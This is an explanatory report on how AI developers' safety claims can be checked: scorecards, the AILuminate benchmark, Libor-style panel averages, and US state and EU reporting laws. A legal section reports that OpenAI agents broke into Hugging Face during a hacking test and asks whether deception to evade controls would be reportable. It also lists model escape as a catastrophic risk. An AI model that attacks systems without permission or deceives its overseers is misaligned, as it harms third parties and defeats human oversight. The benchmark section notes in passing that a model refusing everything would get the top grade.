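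*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on eight commitments to the Biden administration, which fifteen developers made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% (25 of 30) and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was 53%.

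The researchers accepted only documents that the companies had released, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This is fair in the sense that every company controls its own score, but it also removes the evidence most likely to contradict a company. If a newspaper showed that a developer didn't protect children as it had claimed, the researchers would still use the developer's claim and ignore the newspaper's report.

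A company can score zero on a commitment it has kept, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0% for securing their models' weights, but a company may have good reason not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves, and some of the 11 don't develop many models of their own. Wang and colleagues argue that companies should back public promises with public evidence, and recommend that future commitments specify in advance what would count as proof.

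In the transparency index a year later, 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to the index itself, which had prompted companies to disclose new information. A company's security score can therefore rise because it discloses more, even if its security hasn't changed. The two studies also share a method and two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, so they are less independent than their different subjects suggest.

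The AI Safety Index also rewards publication, but less automatically. In its safety frameworks domain, xAI got a D for a framework whose thresholds reviewers considered "effectively non-binding". Mistral and DeepSeek, which had published no framework, got Fs. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also lacked a framework but each got a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams.

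### A benchmark that doesn't ask the company

An outside body can avoid relying on company documents by testing the models itself. MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include Google and Meta, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and breaches of privacy. MLCommons collected about 24,000 prompts that might draw out a harmful answer and kept half of them hidden for the official test. It uses the same group of AI models for every company to judge whether each answer breaks the rules.

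Most of the grades compare a model with a reference system built from small, openly available models. Suppose the reference gives unacceptable answers to 4% of the prompts. (The percentage is invented.)

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference does | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate | 0.1% to 2% |
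| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference's rate | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference's rate | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's rate | Above 12% |

A model that fails on 3% of prompts would get "good". If MLCommons later adopted a better reference that failed on only 1.5%, the same model would fail at twice the reference's rate and drop to "fair" without having changed. Relative grades keep up with progress in the industry, but they can't show whether a model is safe enough, and readers need the underlying percentages to compare one year with another. Only "excellent" has a fixed threshold, fewer than 12 unacceptable answers on 12,000 hidden prompts, and no model in the first round met it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "very good", while GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got "good".

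A company can't raise its AILuminate grade by publishing a policy or answering a survey. It also can't choose the questions or the grader, or report only the best of five runs. This removes several ways a self-reported score can mislead. But without an enclave, a company that runs its model on its own servers sees the hidden prompts, and MLCommons has to trust it not to keep them for training.

The benchmark also covers less than the scorecards do. Version 1.0 used single prompts, so it didn't test what a model does during hours of work with tools. A model that refused everything would get the top grade. The benchmark can't show how a company supervises its internal models or whether it would delay a dangerous release. The AI graders may also share blind spots with the models they grade. MLCommons is a consortium that includes some of the companies whose models it grades, which is a reason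 to open its raw results to outside checks.

### Meta and Google change places

Meta's position depends on the scorecard and the year. Comparing Meta only with Google avoids the problem that each scorecard covers a different list of companies.

| Scorecard | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency index, 2023 | 40 | 54 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 47 | 60 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 41 | 31 |
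| SaferAI's scores for frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026, overall | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026, safety frameworks only | C | C- |

Meta led Google by 13 or 14 points in the first two transparency indexes, when Meta published a lot about how it built its models. By 2025, Meta was 10 points behind Google. It had released Llama 4 without a technical report and no longer disclosed several things it had disclosed about Llama 2. Stricter questions in the 2025 index may explain some of Meta's drop, but Google faced the same questions and lost only 6 points.

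In SaferAI's study, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's contains more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also covers matters outside the framework, such as safety research, outside testing and the treatment of whistleblowers, and Meta did worse on several of these. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

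That doesn't explain the last row of the table, which covers only frameworks. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators and evidence for that domain from SaferAI, though its own reviewers did the scoring. Google DeepMind and Meta had both revised their frameworks in the meantime, so the change of order may reflect the new texts. It may also reflect different judgement, since Meta led by only one point in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight, and Google DeepMind leads only in risk treatment, the measures a company would take to reduce a risk, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would have 21.8% and Meta 21.0%.

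## Panel reporting and trimmed averages

In panel reporting, a fixed group of firms each submit a figure about themselves, and an administrator publishes one combined value, whereas scorecards grade each company separately. The administrator can keep the individual figures secret, so AI developers might use a panel to report safety spending that they wouldn't publish under their own names. Banks used a similar method to set interest rates for decades, and some of them cheated. The investigations that followed show in detail which kinds of cheating the method can withstand.

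### How banks set Libor

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a daily estimate of what big banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set interest on mortgages and company loans, and traders used it for swaps, in which one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other a rate that moves with the market. At least $300 trillion of contracts referred to Libor, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012).

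Every working morning, each bank on a panel estimated the rates at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 o'clock, for loans of various lengths. A bank had to give a rate for a three-month dollar loan even if it didn't need one.

When the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, fined Barclays, its *Final Notice* (2012) described the calculation. Until February 2011, 16 banks submitted US dollar rates. The data company Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest, then averaged the other eight. It also published every bank's submission each day.

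Euribor, the equivalent rate for euros, used a larger panel and trimmed less. From 2005 to 2010, at least 40 banks took part, and Thomson Reuters dropped the highest and lowest 15% of their estimates. With 40 banks, that removes six estimates at each end and leaves 28. Euribor banks also estimated the rate that one sound bank would offer another, whereas Libor banks estimated their own borrowing costs.

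### Eight developers and one exaggeration

Both rates were trimmed means. To calculate one, sort the n reports from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₙ, and drop k of them at each end. The trimmed mean is

(xₖ₊₁ + xₖ₊₂ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) ÷ (n − 2k)

For dollar Libor, n was 16 and k was 4, so the divisor was 8.

Suppose eight developers report spending 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 30% of their research budgets on safety. The plain mean is 8.75%, which is higher than six of the eight reports, because the 30% report pulls it up. If the administrator drops the two lowest and two highest reports, the remaining 4, 5, 6 and 8% average 5.75%.

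Now the developer at 2% claims 40%. The administrator drops that claim, but the trimmed average still rises to 7.75%. Because the false 40% is now the highest figure, the truthfully reported 12% is no longer among the top two, so the administrator counts it. The truthfully reported 4% is now among the lowest two, so the administrator drops it.

| What the developers report | Plain mean | Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | Median |
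| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 8.75% | 5.75% | 5.5% |
| The one at 2% claims 40% | 13.5% | 7.75% | 7% |
| Those at 2 and 3% claim 40% | 18.1% | 14% | 10% |
| Those at 2, 3 and 4% claim 40% | 22.6% | 22.5% | 21% |
| All eight double their true figure | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% |

If the administrator drops the k highest and k lowest reports, and no more than k reports are false, the average of the rest lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. This is because any false report outside that range must be among the k highest or k lowest, so the administrator drops it.

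The guarantee no longer applies when three reports are false and only two are dropped at each end. The trimmed mean in the table is 22.5%, still below the highest honest report of 30%. But if the three false reports had each been 100%, the trimmed mean would have been 37.5%, more than any honest developer reported.

The guarantee is also weak when honest reports vary widely. Here they run from 4% to 30%, so two false claims of 40% raise the trimmed mean from 5.75% to 14% without taking it outside the honest range.

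Trimming removes the reward for an extreme claim. The developer whose true figure is 2% would raise the result to 7.75% by claiming 12%, and claiming 40% or 90% would raise it no further. It is therefore better off telling a moderate lie, because that is harder to spot.

Trimming does not correct the average when all developers exaggerate in the same proportion. If all eight double their figures, the trimmed mean doubles too. The method protects against reports that differ from the rest, and here no report is more exaggerated than the others.

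### What the traders at Barclays did

Barclays helped set Libor and also held contracts whose value depended on it. Its traders knew each day how much they would gain or lose if the rate moved by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). They asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's rates to raise or lower them, and one trader set calendar reminders to ask. The FSA counted at least 173 such requests about dollar Libor, 58 about Euribor and 26 about yen Libor between 2005 and 2009.

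On Friday 10 March 2006, a trader asked for a low three-month dollar rate on the following Monday because about 80 billion depended on it. On Monday the submitter wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting." He meant that he was submitting 4.90% when he should have submitted 4.91%.

If the whole amount was in dollars and earned three months' interest, one basis point on the published rate was worth $2 million (80 billion × 0.0001 ÷ 4). Barclays was one of 16 banks, and the published rate was an average of eight submissions, so moving its own submission by one basis point could move the rate by at most an eighth of a basis point. The false report would therefore have gained the desk no more than about $250,000. That was still a large gain for a small change, and the traders could ask for another the next day. They made requests on 16 of the 20 submission days in February 2006.

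Some traders hoped that Barclays would be "kicked out" of the average, which makes sense for the same reason that a claim of 40% works in the invented panel. If Barclays moved from the middle of the panel to the bottom, Thomson Reuters would exclude its rate, and a previously excluded low rate would take its place in the average.

The FSA compared 111 requests about dollar Libor with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. Some would have matched by chance, since rates also move for ordinary reasons, so the percentage alone proves little. The messages making the requests are much stronger evidence. One submitter also confirmed shifting rates by one or two basis points to comply, although another denied taking requests into account.

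Barclays' traders also made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, mostly about Euribor. In October 2006, one of them tried to arrange high one-month rates with traders at three other banks on the panel. Euribor's trim would remove six banks' submissions at each end, so four banks couldn't have pushed the rate outside the range of honest submissions. But they could profit from moving it a fraction of a basis point.

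The range of honest submissions was probably narrow, at least before the financial crisis. On 19 February 2007, Barclays raised its three-month Euribor submission by two basis points, and the number of banks submitting higher rates than Barclays fell from 26 on the previous working day to one. When most of a panel agrees to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, a guarantee that the trimmed average stays inside the honest range is useful. It would be much less useful for developers whose honest figures run from 2% to 30%.

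During the crisis, Barclays had a different reason to report falsely. Journalists treated a high Libor submission as a sign that a bank was having trouble borrowing. Barclays' submissions were among the highest, and its managers told the submitters to lower them. The FSA wrote that these instructions followed concerns among senior managers, but that their origin was unclear. The US commodities regulator, the CFTC (2012), found that members of senior management had directed the false reports.

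Barclays believed other banks were submitting rates that were too low. It had an interest in believing this, but every bank on the panel had the same motive to look healthy. If all 16 had submitted rates 0.3 percentage points too low, Libor would have been 0.3 points too low, and no amount of trimming would have corrected it.

Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009. Staff raised concerns with its compliance department three times in 2007 and 2008, and the department failed to deal with them properly. The FSA fined the bank £59.5 million and the CFTC fined it $200 million. By February 2013, British and American regulators had fined three banks more than $2.6 billion in total, according to IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). (IOSCO is the International Organization of Securities Commissions, to which market regulators around the world belong.)

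### From estimates to recorded trades

The British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review Libor. He thought replacing it at once would cause too much disruption, so he proposed ten reforms. The most important would require banks to support their submissions with records of real transactions. They would have to keep those records and have outside auditors check them regularly. He recommended abolishing the rate for any currency or length of loan that had too few trades to check against.

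Wheatley also wanted a new administrator to replace the British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade body, and a law that would let the regulator supervise the administrator and the people who submitted rates. He recommended keeping individual submissions secret for three months to reduce banks' incentive to submit rates that made them look healthy. HM Treasury announced that the government accepted all his recommendations. From April 2013, making false or misleading statements in relation to setting Libor was a specific crime in Britain.

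He decided against calculating Libor from trades alone, because banks made so few of the relevant loans that a handful of deals at unusual prices could move the rate. Besides sending requests, Barclays' traders had sometimes encouraged colleagues to bid or trade at rates that might influence other banks' submissions. But a bank can lose money on a false bid if somebody accepts it, whereas a false estimate costs it nothing unless it gets caught.

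IOSCO's principles extended this approach to other benchmarks, as recommendations for administrators and submitters everywhere. Under Principle 7, a benchmark must be based on an active market where independent buyers and sellers make observable trades. When there are few or no trades that day, the administrator may still rely on offers or earlier trades. Principle 8 calls for a published ranking of the kinds of evidence, usually with a firm's own completed transactions first. The CFTC had already imposed a similar ranking on Barclays, according to Banking Day's *CFTC sets de facto rules for Libor*. The bank had to start with its own trades from that day and could use weaker evidence only when it had nothing better.

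Other IOSCO principles cover audits, whistleblowing, a code of conduct for submitters and the records an administrator must keep. The administrator is supposed to check submissions for errors before publication and for odd patterns afterwards. The pay of staff who help set a benchmark should not depend on whether it rises or falls.

Progress was slow. When IOSCO reviewed the administrators of three interest-rate benchmarks in 2014, it found that they still had work to do, particularly on having enough data, according to its statement on Mondo Visione. The dollar Libor panel did not stop until June 2023. Its main replacement in the United States, SOFR, is based on the prices of actual overnight loans secured by government bonds, so there is no estimate that anyone could be asked to shade by one basis point.

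### What a panel of AI developers would lack

AI safety spending has no such market. When a developer assigns 1,000 chips to its alignment team, no outsider buys or sells anything, so other firms have no price to observe. A safety panel would have to start with reports not backed by transactions, which Libor's reformers were trying to move away from.

An administrator could still rank the kinds of evidence it accepts, perhaps preferring logged chip-hours that an auditor had sampled, then payroll records, and accepting a manager's estimate only as a last resort. It could also publish how many of the eight figures rested on each kind. If seven were managers' estimates, readers would know to give little weight to a change from 5.75% to 6%.

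Definitions would be a bigger problem than they were for Libor. Every bank on the panel answered the same question, whereas developers have no shared list of what counts as safety spending. Dropping the developer that reported 30% would not fix this, since those left in the average may also be using different definitions. The panel would have to agree on which costs to count before anyone submitted a number.

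The small number of frontier developers makes trimming less effective. In the eight-firm example, three false reports are enough to distort the trimmed average. The administrator could drop three reports at each end instead, but the published figure would then be the average of only two reports. Euribor had a larger panel, so it could drop six reports at each end and still average the remaining 28.

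Statistical checks would also have little data. A response to the Wheatley Review called for regular screening of Libor submissions for signs of collusion, and named Abrantes-Metz, an economist who had helped to identify possible problems with Libor in 2008. A panel of 16 banks produces about 4,000 submissions a year for a single loan length, enough to show that a bank's rates dip whenever a certain contract falls due. Eight AI developers reporting once a year would take 500 years to produce as many.

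A panel could combine test results, such as the share of runs in which each company's model attacks a target without permission, in the same way. But the companies use different tasks, harnesses and graders, so the average would mix different quantities. Developers already publish many of these results individually, and readers would learn more from one test used by all the companies than from an average of eight different tests.

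### Keeping one firm's figure secret

Confidentiality is the best argument for a panel. A developer that spends 2% on safety might refuse to publish that figure but give it to an administrator who promised to release only the average. It would also have less reason to lie, since nobody would praise or blame it for its own number. Wheatley proposed the three-month delay for the same reason.

But the developers would still share an interest in a high average, which they could show to a government considering regulation. Secrecy might make this worse, because outsiders could no longer see the individual reports and question the odd ones. The researchers and journalists who doubted Libor could look up what each bank had submitted that morning.

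If a law later required every developer to match the panel's average, the incentive would reverse, and developers that spent little on safety would want the average to be low. An administrator would need to know how people planned to use the average before it could guess which way developers were likely to skew it.

A published average can also reveal individual figures. Suppose the administrator publishes the plain mean of 8.75%, and then the developer that reported 30% leaves the panel. If the other seven report the same figures as before, the new mean is 5.71%. Anyone can multiply each mean by the number of members to get totals of 70 and 40, and the difference is the departed developer's 30%.

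Trimming hides that developer better. The administrator now drops the two highest and two lowest of the seven reports and averages the remaining 4, 5 and 6%, so the result falls from 5.75% to 5%. Subtracting the totals as before (23 − 15) gives 8%, the figure of a developer still on the panel. Only a reader who already knew most of the figures could work out which developer. Rounding the published result to the nearest whole percentage would help.

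Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities worry when rivals exchange information about their costs and plans. A developer that learned how much its competitors spent on safety could estimate how much they had left for building better models. Until 2023, US agencies' healthcare guidance, which other industries also used, described exchanges the agencies would not normally challenge. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to draw on at least five firms, with none contributing more than 25% of it.

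The eight-developer panel could easily meet the first two conditions. It is less clear whether it could meet the third, because eight firms report but only four remain in the trimmed mean, each with exactly 25% of the weight. The agencies have since withdrawn the guidance without replacing it with an equally simple rule, so the developers would probably want legal advice before sharing any figures.

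### Who drops out of the average

Even if the panel reports honestly, a trimmed mean might be the wrong number to publish. Libor's users wanted to know what a typical bank paid, so it made sense to ignore the extremes, but in AI safety the extremes may matter most. If the developers at 2% and 3% stopped all their safety work, the trimmed mean would stay at 5.75%, although the public would want to know. The administrator could also publish the lowest figure without a name, but that would weaken the promise of secrecy that persuaded the developer to report it.

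Developers can also raise the average by not joining the panel. If those at 2 and 3% never join, the panel has six members, and dropping the two highest and two lowest figures leaves 6 and 8%, which average 7%, although nobody has lied. Wheatley suggested that regulators might need powers to make banks take part in Libor, and they would probably need similar powers for a safety panel.

A panel average could even reduce safety spending. The developer at 12% would learn that it spends about twice as much as its typical competitor, and its finance director might push for cuts.

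The eight-developer panel is only an illustration. Q16 PBC, the company behind a service called Frontier Watch, planned to start an actual AI panel in October 2026, but for a different purpose. It wanted independent volunteers to assess global AI capability every quarter and asked that they not work for any developer they assess.

That rule avoids the conflict of interest that ruined Libor, but the volunteers also lack inside knowledge of the companies. Using a model lets them form a reasonable opinion of how capable it is, but not of what share of its maker's budget went to safety.

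### Medians, surveys and leave-one-out tests

The median is the middle report or, in an even-sized panel, the average of the middle two. It is the trimmed mean that drops as many reports as possible. For eight developers, it drops three at each end, so the guarantee covers three false reports instead of two. If the developers at 2, 3 and 4% all claimed 100%, the median would be 21%, and the trimmed mean that drops two at each end would be 37.5%.

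HM Treasury's Wheatley Review considered a median for Libor but rejected it because a median does less smoothing, so a single bank could move it more easily. This is true of small changes near the middle. If the developer at 6% claims 7%, the median rises by half a point and the trimmed mean by only a quarter. The objection was a good one for Libor, because the banks that cheated made small changes. In a safety panel, a generous definition could turn 3% into 20%, so large exaggerations are probably the greater danger and the median looks better.

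He also considered picking one submission at random from the middle half of the panel, so that no bank could be sure its own report would affect the rate. But the rate would have fluctuated from day to day. With the eight developers, the published figure could be 4% one year and 8% the next even if none of them changed its spending.

Official surveys of business research don't trim, because they are meant to measure total spending. A share calculated from totals can be very different from a trimmed mean. Suppose one of the eight developers has a research budget of $50 billion and the others have $5 billion each. Safety's share of their combined research spending is 5.2% if the largest developer is the one at 2%, and 20% if it is the one at 30%. The trimmed mean is 5.75% in both cases, because it gives a small company as much weight as a large one.

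Government surveys have several advantages over a voluntary panel. US law requires companies to answer the government's annual survey of business research and requires the officials who run it to keep the answers confidential. Most rich countries base their surveys on the OECD's definition of research. A government could add a question about AI safety once it had defined the term.

Statistical offices also have rules for withholding totals that would reveal one company's figures. Say three developers spend $2 billion, $1.5 billion and $100 million on safety, for a total of $3.6 billion. The second-largest can subtract its own spending to learn that the largest spends at most $2.1 billion, which is only 5% above the true figure. An office that considered this too close would not publish the total. Because there are so few frontier developers, it might have to withhold many totals.

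Even a compulsory survey can be badly wrong. In 2022, Britain's Office for National Statistics raised its estimate of business research spending in 2020 by about £16 billion, or more than half, largely because it had missed research at small firms. Frontier developers are few and well known, so a statistics office would be unlikely to miss one, but it could more easily miss safety work in departments that don't call it that.

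Anyone with the individual figures can check how much an average depends on any one of them by recalculating it with each figure left out in turn. For the eight developers, this leave-one-out test gives plain means from 5.7% to 9.7%. The trimmed means range only from 5% to 6.3%, so no single developer has a large effect on them. The test can't detect exaggeration shared by all eight, because doubling every figure would double both ranges.

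Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, applied this test to an AI incident index they built for insurers. The index is a plain average of four series: incidents in a public database, lawsuits, OpenAI's reports of harmful content and complaints, and Anthropic's reports of banned accounts and harmful content. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had the data. By 2025 the average had risen to 3.77.

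Incidents in 2025 were 2.54 times their starting level if OpenAI's series is left out, and 5.94 times if the public database is left out. The second figure is odd because removing one of four series from a plain average can raise it by a third at most, in this case to 5.03. The likely explanation is that some series have no data for 2023, so leaving one out also changes the starting point. When Trout and colleagues left out both the database and the lawsuits, the index reached 145.8, which they attribute to the missing data.

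Their main conclusion, which concerns the ratio of incidents to use, is more robust. They estimate that use of frontier AI grew about 19-fold over the same period, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations they tried, and the exception used only the two companies' disclosures to measure incidents.

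Leaving out one series at a time can't correct for the fact that those disclosures depend on how hard a developer looks for misuse. When Anthropic bans more accounts, the index counts more incidents, although the company may only have become better at catching misuse, and a developer that stopped looking would improve its figures.

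## Legal duties to report truthfully

Joining a reporting panel is voluntary, but three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report on safety and set penalties for misleading reports.

| Law | Takes effect | Main reports | Who checks them | Maximum penalty for a false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; results of risk assessments; incidents within 15 days | A state office reviews incident reports; no audit | $1 million per violation |
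| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same; incidents within 72 hours | A new state office; no audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same; incidents within 72 hours | An independent auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Technical documents and serious incidents, sent to regulators | The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

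The state laws place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

### California's ban on false statements

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, which developers used to publish voluntarily, can now fulfil this reporting duty.

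California's SB 53 forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a developer reported that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 2% of tests, but its logs showed 10%, California's attorney general could sue. SB 53 wouldn't apply to a false figure about how often the model insults customers, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

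The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This might cover a mislabelled spreadsheet column, but it would not cover deleting the failures. A manager who sincerely believed the 2% figure but never looked at the logs might fail the reasonableness requirement.

SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for them. For large developers, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic spends about $1 million every 15 minutes. A company would probably worry more about a lawsuit that forced it to hand over its test logs than about the fine.

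SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check whether a system card is accurate. An earlier draft included annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law has none. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted original for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions later.

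Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries cover models that customers never see, which outside evaluators often can't write about. But these reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public can't see them.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Nobody is known to have died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so unless the damage was enormous, the attack would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, OpenAI wouldn't have to report it if the deception took place within a test designed to provoke deception. The agents were taking a hacking test, and it is debatable whether that test fits the exception. California's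 November lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites the attack, may give a court reason to consider such questions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act copies most of SB 53, including its ban on false statements and its good-faith defence. An earlier version prohibited false statements only if a developer made them "knowingly", according to National Law Review. The amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026) drops that word, so the state doesn't have to prove that a company knew its report was false.

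New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay the office's costs. They must file an ownership statement with the office, and pay $1,000 a day if they fail to correct false information in it. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation if it decides they would improve safety and transparency.

Illinois goes furthest towards verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audits begin in 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must also publish a redacted audit report within 30 days, according to *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a summary by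 the technology distributor Carahsoft.

How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditor checks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objected that a similar federal audit proposed by OpenAI would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified. A developer could pass such an audit by promising one easy biology test and running it properly. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted report with a regulator, who could then look for omissions.

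But even a narrow audit could catch the false 2% figure if the developer had promised accurate records in its framework and the auditor read the logs. Under SB 53 alone, the false figure might go unnoticed until an employee complained.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about the people who do such audits. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly says that no developer has to hire one.

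A developer might get an audit under the state's standards anyway, because the audit would be relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if somebody sued over harm from a model. The agency can withdraw the designation of an organisation that misrepresents something in an audit report, so auditors have a reason to report accurately.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI rules, and the state can remove those who break the law's requirements and refer them to the attorney general. Registered auditors can't seek a job with the company they are auditing during the audit or take on work where a financial interest would compromise them. An earlier version also banned them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *AB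 1405* (2026). Without that ban, an auditor could go easy on a company and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

### The EU's power to test models

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

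The AI Office can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. No US state law in the table explicitly gives a regulator similar powers. The Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $138 million, which is 3% of its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, and it will be much higher once the Commission can use 2026 revenue.

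The AI Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched and couldn't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does. NPR describes outside evaluation as something the EU recommends but doesn't require.

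### No required figure for safety spending

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to report what it spends on safety. Illinois's SB 315 takes its main reporting requirements from those laws, and law firms' summaries of it don't mention a figure for safety spending. The EU's rules come closest to requiring one. Developers must tell regulators on request how much computing power they used to train a model, and under the EU's code of practice their directors oversee the money, staff and computing power for managing serious risks. But neither rule produces a figure for the share of a developer's resources that goes to safety.

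A developer can face legal risk even for figures it volunteers. If it claimed to use 20% of its computing power to prevent catastrophes but actually used 2%, California could argue that it had made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer would probably reply that it used a broader definition of safety. Publishing its definition could make that defence much harder, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise against it.

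New York's office could probably require developers to report their safety spending without a new law, because it can write its own reporting rules. It would first have to define what counts as safety spending.

### Fraud and exaggerated AI claims

Older fraud laws also cover safety claims, regardless of how much computing power went into a model. Liability for a false prospectus applies to offering documents, but Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, can apply to any public statement that misleads investors, which could include a system card or a blog post. The SEC would have to show that the statement was misleading about something important to investors, and that the company knew this or was reckless. Shareholders who sue must also show that they relied on the statement, directly or through the market price, and lost money because of it.

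The SEC has already punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. One of its first cases was against Delphia, a small investment adviser.

1. The statement. Between 2019 and 2023, Delphia claimed that it used machine learning on its clients' own data, such as their spending and social media activity, to choose investments.
2. The evidence. When SEC examiners inspected the firm in 2021, Delphia admitted that it had not used the data this way and had not built the algorithm to do so. It corrected some documents but kept making similar claims in its advertising.
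3. The penalty. In March 2024, Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and accepted an order to stop, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The SEC only had to judge whether Delphia's algorithm existed, not how good it was. It could also inspect the firm, because investment advisers must open their records to SEC examiners. No US agency routinely inspects AI developers' safety records in the same way.

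Penalties for misleading investors about AI range from no fine to a possible prison sentence. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about how far its AI took restaurant orders without human help, but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad did so by hand and the true rate of automation was effectively zero. The charges carry up to 20 years in prison.

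The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, doesn't need to prove that a company meant to deceive anybody, so consumer law has a lower bar than securities fraud in this respect. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a developer advertised its model as "tested safe for children" without having run a suitable test, the FTC could act without proving that the model was unsafe.

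An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others across the industry. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. The FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so it could compare their published safety claims with the records behind them.

### Why "98%" is easier to disprove than "safe"

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. The tool's underlying model was trained on academic writing, so it was less accurate on other text. Workado settled without a fine, but it must now have reliable evidence for such claims, and each violation of an FTC order can cost more than $50,000.

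The FTC could measure Workado's detector against the accuracy figure the company claimed. If Workado had only called the detector "highly accurate", the FTC would first have had to show what customers took those words to mean. Workado might have answered that it meant accurate compared with rival products, or accurate on essays.

Courts also treat some claims as too vague for anyone to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a health insurer had described its commitment to following the rules, and shareholders sued after regulators found serious violations. A US appeals court ruled against the shareholders because the company's statements were too generic to mislead a reasonable investor. Courts would probably treat a developer's claim that "we take safety seriously" in much the same way.

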